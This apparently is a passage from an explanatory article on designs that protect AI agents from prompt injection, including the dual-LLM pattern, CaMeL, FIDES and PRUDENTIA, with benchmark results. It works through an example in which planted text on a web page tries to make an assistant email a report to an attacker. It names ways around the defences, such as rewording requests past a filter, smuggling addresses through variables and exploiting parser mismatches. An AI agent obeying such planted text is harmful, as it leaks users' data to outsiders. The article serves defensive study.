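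Five of the 24 variants rephrase a forbidden request so that it sounds harmless. To detect these, the design uses a language model that compares each operation with the user's original request. The paper calls this layer advisory but elsewhere lists the protection against these attacks as cryptographic. A signature can show that a prompt came from Dana's request, but not whether it kept the same meaning. An attacker could search for wording that this model accepts, as with other filters.

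The paper defers its full evaluation details until acceptance, so readers can't yet check how many harmless requests its claim of no false positives is based on. Its first author, Mohan Rajagopalan, works at MACAW Security, and the implementation extends the MACAW platform. The company has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent test is more important. Anyone can check the theorems from the rules without such a test.

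### Separating the planner from the page

Willison proposed a different approach in April 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern. One model plans the task and can use tools, but reads only trusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

For Dana's request, the planner would write these steps:

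1. Fetch the supplier's page and store it as PAGE.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the delivery date in PAGE and store the answer as DATE.
3. Insert DATE into the report.
4. Email the report to Ravi.

The planner takes Ravi's name from Dana's request and never reads the page. The planted text can take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can't send email, and its answer goes into DATE. At worst, Ravi receives a report with a wrong date or nonsense in it.

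The pattern is weaker when an action's details must come from the untrusted text. If Dana had asked the assistant to send the report to the contact named on the page, the planner would have used the quarantined model to get the address. The attacker could have supplied their own address, even though the planner called the right tool.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this gap. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

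If Dana asks to send the report to the contact on the page, the address comes from the web page, so a policy that accepts only recipients named by the user will deny the email. In the original task, the recipient came from Dana's request, so the policy can allow it.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). But this guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and of the software that enforces them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for agents, reports holes in CaMeL's defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow.

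In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace Python with a restricted form of Scala, a language whose compiler can check which resources each part of a program may use. Code that processes classified text cannot also access a file or the network, so a program that would leak the text fails to compile. They report no significant loss in task performance.

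### FIDES: labels that restrict later actions

A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out tasks where the agent must read something before deciding what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planner read untrusted text but restricts what it can do afterwards.

Each piece of data has two labels. The first is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The second lists who may read the data. If new data comes from *x* and *y*, then

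readers(new data) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

This can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco has emailed to ask about them. After reading both emails, the agent can write a reply, but the reply's only permitted reader is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the figures to Marco without approval.

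FIDES hides a tool result in a variable if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. For Dana's task, the planner can leave the page hidden and use a quarantined model to extract the date, much as in the two-model pattern. It can also open the page, but FIDES labels everything the planner proposes from then on "untrusted".

Suppose it opens the page and the planted text takes over. The report's permitted readers are Dana, Ravi and Omar, and the overridden planner proposes an email to the outside address. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for email allows a message in either of two cases:

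- Every recipient may read the content, and the message contains no untrusted link.
- The planner made the call while its context was still trusted.

Neither applies to the outside address, so the software blocks the email. The planner could still send the report to Ravi, since he is a permitted reader.

This policy doesn't check where the recipient's address came from. If Dana asked for the report to go to the contact on the page, a planner that kept the page hidden could pass on the attacker's address from a variable. The planner's context would still be trusted, so the policy would allow the email. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message. That rule would stop the email, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing what Dana asked.

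Some decisions need only a little information from the page. The planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the supplier has confirmed an order, and software can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't put an address in it. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

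### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a fixed attack that names the agent's tools. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES with the checks on.

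In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer can't label fields this way because they don't have a list of future attacks. If they wrongly trust a field, the software will treat an injection there as trusted text.

The checks also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, using two of OpenAI's older models:

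| Environment | GPT-4o, ordinary planner | GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | o1, ordinary planner | o1, FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, o1 completed about 84% of tasks without a defence and 61% with FIDES. With policy checks added to the ordinary planner, it completed 44%, so hiding untrusted text recovered about 16 points. The losses with o1 were largest in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of tasks require the agent to read data before choosing what to do, compared with at most 10% in workspace and travel.

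Some of these failures are intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent when an outsider could have written the file.

The choice of policy can greatly affect how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents with only AgentDojo's built-in defence completed 83.7% of tasks. Adding the FIDES policy reduced this to 33.2%, while adding a policy that tracks where data came from reduced it to 62.5%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* also cites a revised evaluation of Progent, the tool-restricting defence that AutoDojo failed to break. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. These figures can't be used to rank the designs because the studies used different models and policies.

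### Fewer approvals instead of fewer tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of FIDES and CaMeL. In the tests, an undefended agent can take any action without approval, but many real products ask the user to approve important ones. A fairer comparison would count the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy.

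The PRUDENTIA agent adds two features to FIDES. The planner receives the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to "trusted". For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA raised task completion without approvals by up to 9% over FIDES and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

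Endorsement moves the risk to the person who gives it. If Dana endorses the supplier's page without noticing the planted text, the planner's context stays trusted after it reads the page. The email policy would then allow the report to go to the outside address.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures how the number of agents in a system, their connections and their tools affect how many tasks fail because of these checks. The study found that better system design can recover some of those tasks, but only up to a limit. It suggests that further progress will need safe ways to relax the labels.

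Developers can already try the approach. Microsoft reports that GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can now label its results. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for checking those labels, though only for some tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a module for building agents with these checks.

### Why a larger token budget doesn't help

In FIDES, the verdict on an email depends on the proposed call and the labels:

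verdict = allow(call, labels).

This function doesn't take the text of the supplier's page as an input. The software labels the page as untrusted because of where it came from, so the label is the same whatever text the attacker puts there. A longer or better injection may make the model more likely to propose an email to the outside address, but the verdict on that email is still "deny".

More attempts don't help the attacker either, because each one has zero chance of success. A filter that scans the page can't guarantee this, because its result depends on the page's wording.

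A larger budget still helps the attacker choose which permitted action the assistant takes. Against FIDES, the attacker might be unable to send the report outside the company but could search for text that makes the assistant send it to Omar, who is allowed to read it but wasn't an intended recipient. A developer should therefore judge a policy by the most harmful action it permits, and assume that a determined attacker will eventually make the assistant take that action.

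More attempts can also reveal more information. FIDES blocks direct transfers of secret data but doesn't hide which tools the agent chooses. If that choice depends on a secret, an observer may learn a little about it from each run. An attacker could also look for ordinary bugs, such as an address that the policy check and the mail server interpret differently. Developers can fix such bugs in code without retraining the model.

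### What the software still can't check

If the supplier's page contains a false delivery date, all these designs could still send Ravi the report with that date in it, because the email is permitted and the recipient is right. Costa and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They didn't count one AgentDojo attack, which made the agent recommend a particular place to visit, as a successful injection because it changed only the text of the answer. A stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then Dana's assistant couldn't use the page at all. The application can at least warn the reader that part of the answer came from an untrusted source.

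Policies and labels can also be wrong. *Protecting Context and Prompts* calls policy authoring its biggest limitation ("garbage in, garbage out"). Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but others may have legitimately received it later. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection detector clears it, but the label would then depend on the text again and have the same weaknesses as any filter.

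Copying only part of a design may also weaken it. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence inspired by FIDES on the model GLM-4.6, and three kinds of attack still succeeded in 11.1–22.9% of cases. This shows that a defence can label data and check tool calls and still permit actions that harm the user. It isn't evidence that FIDES itself fails, because the paper distinguishes this defence from the original.

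As with signed prompts, a trusted author can still vouch for harmful text. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, so an employee who pastes a stranger's bug report into such a file may give the stranger's text a trusted label.

Open-ended tasks are the hardest to protect because the user can't list the right actions in advance. If Dana asks her assistant to complete today's items in her to-do app, the right recipients and tools depend on the text of those items. The planner can't work out what to do without reading them, but once it does, the actions they call for may be blocked. For predictable items, Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. An attacker could still cause the wrong choice, and Dana would have to handle or approve any item the list doesn't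 cover.
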